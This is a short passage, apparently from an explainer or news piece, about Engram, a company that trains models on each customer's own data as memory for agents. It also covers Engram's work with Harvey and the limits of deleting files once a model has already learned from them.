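Engram, founded in 2025, goes further by training models on each customer's own information. Its first product lets agents use those models, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. In its June 2026 launch statement, published by Venture Capital Access Online, Engram promised a "continuously improving memory unique to each customer". Keeping customers separate should stop one company's mistakes from reaching another, but many employees' documents could still shape the same model.

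Engram's research with Harvey, the legal AI company, combines the trained model with written notes and document search, so lawyers could check a strange answer against the underlying files. But if an old file had caused the mistake, deleting it wouldn't remove what the model had already learned from it.
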